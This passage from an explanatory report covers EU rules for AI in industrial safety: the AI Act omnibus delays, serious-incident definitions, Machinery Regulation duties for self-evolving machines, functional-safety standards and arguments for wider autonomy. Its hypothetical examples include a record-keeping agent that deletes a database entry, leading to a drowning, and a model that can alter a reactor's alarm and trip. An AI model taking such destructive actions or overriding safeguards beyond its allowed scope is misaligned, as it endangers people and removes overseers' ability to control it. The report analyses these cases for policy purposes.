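| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Additional AI requirements for machinery | Must apply by 2 August 2028 |

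The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the later AI Act dates and entered into force on 27 July. The EU delayed the dates partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

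The omnibus also narrowed the definition of a *safety component*, one of the main grounds for classifying AI as high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software meant solely to save energy has no such function. But the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers health and safety, so an energy-saving controller that could overheat a reactor may still qualify. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, similarly says that software that only optimises performance is excluded if its failure creates no such risk. Considering the consequences of failure is the right test because a controller can overheat a reactor whatever its intended purpose.

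LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* quotes the Act's definition of a *serious incident* as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four results: death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. If the council's record-keeping agent deleted the entry for pump 2 and a driver later drowned as a result, the definition would cover the incident, even though the agent had only edited a database.

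LawAI adds that "property" appears to mean physical objects. On that reading, Grigorev's deleted database would not count as harm to property, but a flooded car could. The word "irreversible" may also exclude a lot, because engineers eventually restore power after almost every blackout. A blackout that killed someone would still count under the first heading.

The definition also leaves out near misses, which is a bigger gap for estimating risk. In the reactor example, there are 100,000 hazardous demands for every accident. Engineers could learn almost nothing about λ from accident reports alone, but they could measure it directly from reports of near misses. LawAI focuses mainly on developers of the most capable AI models and thinks they should have to report some near misses. The argument is at least as strong for industrial controllers.

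### Machines that change their own behaviour

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), deals most directly with self-generated policies. It replaces the old machinery directive on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper. It covers much factory equipment but excludes road vehicles, aircraft, ships, military machines and some nuclear equipment, so other laws govern several of the machines discussed above.

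The regulation allows machinery to change its own behaviour or control logic through learning, which it calls *self-evolving behaviour*. Such a machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

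Safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning also need an assessment by an outside body. One of the regulation's criteria for this stricter treatment is uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risk of new technologies, which is also the difficulty with λ. The European Commission must consider whether the harm is reversible when it judges how serious a risk is.

A manufacturer can avoid a new assessment after each round of learning by planning the learning in advance. The regulation counts a change as a *substantial modification* only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, among other conditions. Planned nightly retraining would therefore not qualify, even if it changed the policy completely. This is practical, since nobody could recertify a machine every day, but it makes the original assessment much harder, because it has to cover every policy the machine might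 learn. It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a model that learns in the factory and stays fixed after sale.

The omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including the Act's provisions on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

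In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticise the change. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and never applies the emergency brake, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They say manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee.

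The delay until August 2028 also applies to AI in other regulated products, but the requirements for machinery don't exist yet, so a company designing a forklift now has to guess what they will be. The Machinery Regulation will help with the missing record in some cases, because it requires self-evolving safety software to store data on its decisions for a year. That duty may not apply if the forklift's model doesn't count as self-evolving.

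### Functional-safety standards

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on equipment acting correctly when needed, such as a trip system closing a valve. IEC 61511 covers functional safety in the process industry. Engineers who follow the standard identify the hazards, assign the necessary risk reduction to protection layers, and specify, build, test and maintain each safety function. They usually use LOPA to calculate how much risk reduction is needed.

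This approach works best when engineers can specify exactly what a device should do and then show that it does it, as with a controller that closes a valve at 110 °C. Recognising a person behind a stack of boxes is harder to specify, and a network that does it well on a million images may still fail on a new one.

Standards bodies have begun to address how AI can be part of a safety function, and how conventional safety functions can supervise it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, discusses both, but as a technical report it offers guidance and sets no requirements for products to meet. In 2025, CISA and its partners found that international AI standards mostly suited office computing, and that AI might not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure. They also said it was unclear whether tools for explaining a model's decisions would be good enough for industrial plants.

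An owner can still meet a conventional standard by keeping AI out of the safety functions. Only the trip system, not the learning controller, then needs a certificate, provided that the hazard analysis assumes a realistic figure for how often the controller will require a trip.

### The case for wider autonomy

Strict limits on AI also have drawbacks, and the alternative is often a person who fails to respond to one alarm in ten. Suppose the reactor's owners add an automatic responder that can only open the cooling valve and stop the feed. If it fails one time in 100, and they count it in the risk estimate instead of the operator, the estimated accident frequency falls from once in a million years to once in ten million. This holds even if the responder uses machine learning, as long as the failure rate is justified and the responder shares no sensors, software or valves with the other layers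 of protection. A rule that required human approval for every action would forbid this responder.

A better controller can also place fewer demands on the protection layers. If a learned policy keeps the temperature steadier and halves the demand rate λ, it also halves the accident frequency, provided the layers are unchanged. Some processes are too fast for people to control, and some jobs put people next to dangerous equipment that software could operate from a distance.

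There is also an economic case for these controllers. The omnibus states that AI can make machinery more efficient, and BCOOLER's energy savings support this. BCOOLER achieved those savings without permission to rewrite the building's protection, so a ban on the top grade would not have reduced them.

The December 2025 guidance may also understate the reliability of current models, which have improved considerably in the year since. A lower rate of invented facts would justify giving them more authority over setpoints and perhaps control logic, but it would be a much weaker reason to give them authority over protection. If a better model cut λ from 0.1 to 0.01 but could also change the alarm and the trip, the reactor's estimated accident frequency would be one in 10,000 years, a hundred times higher than with the old controller and its separate safeguards.
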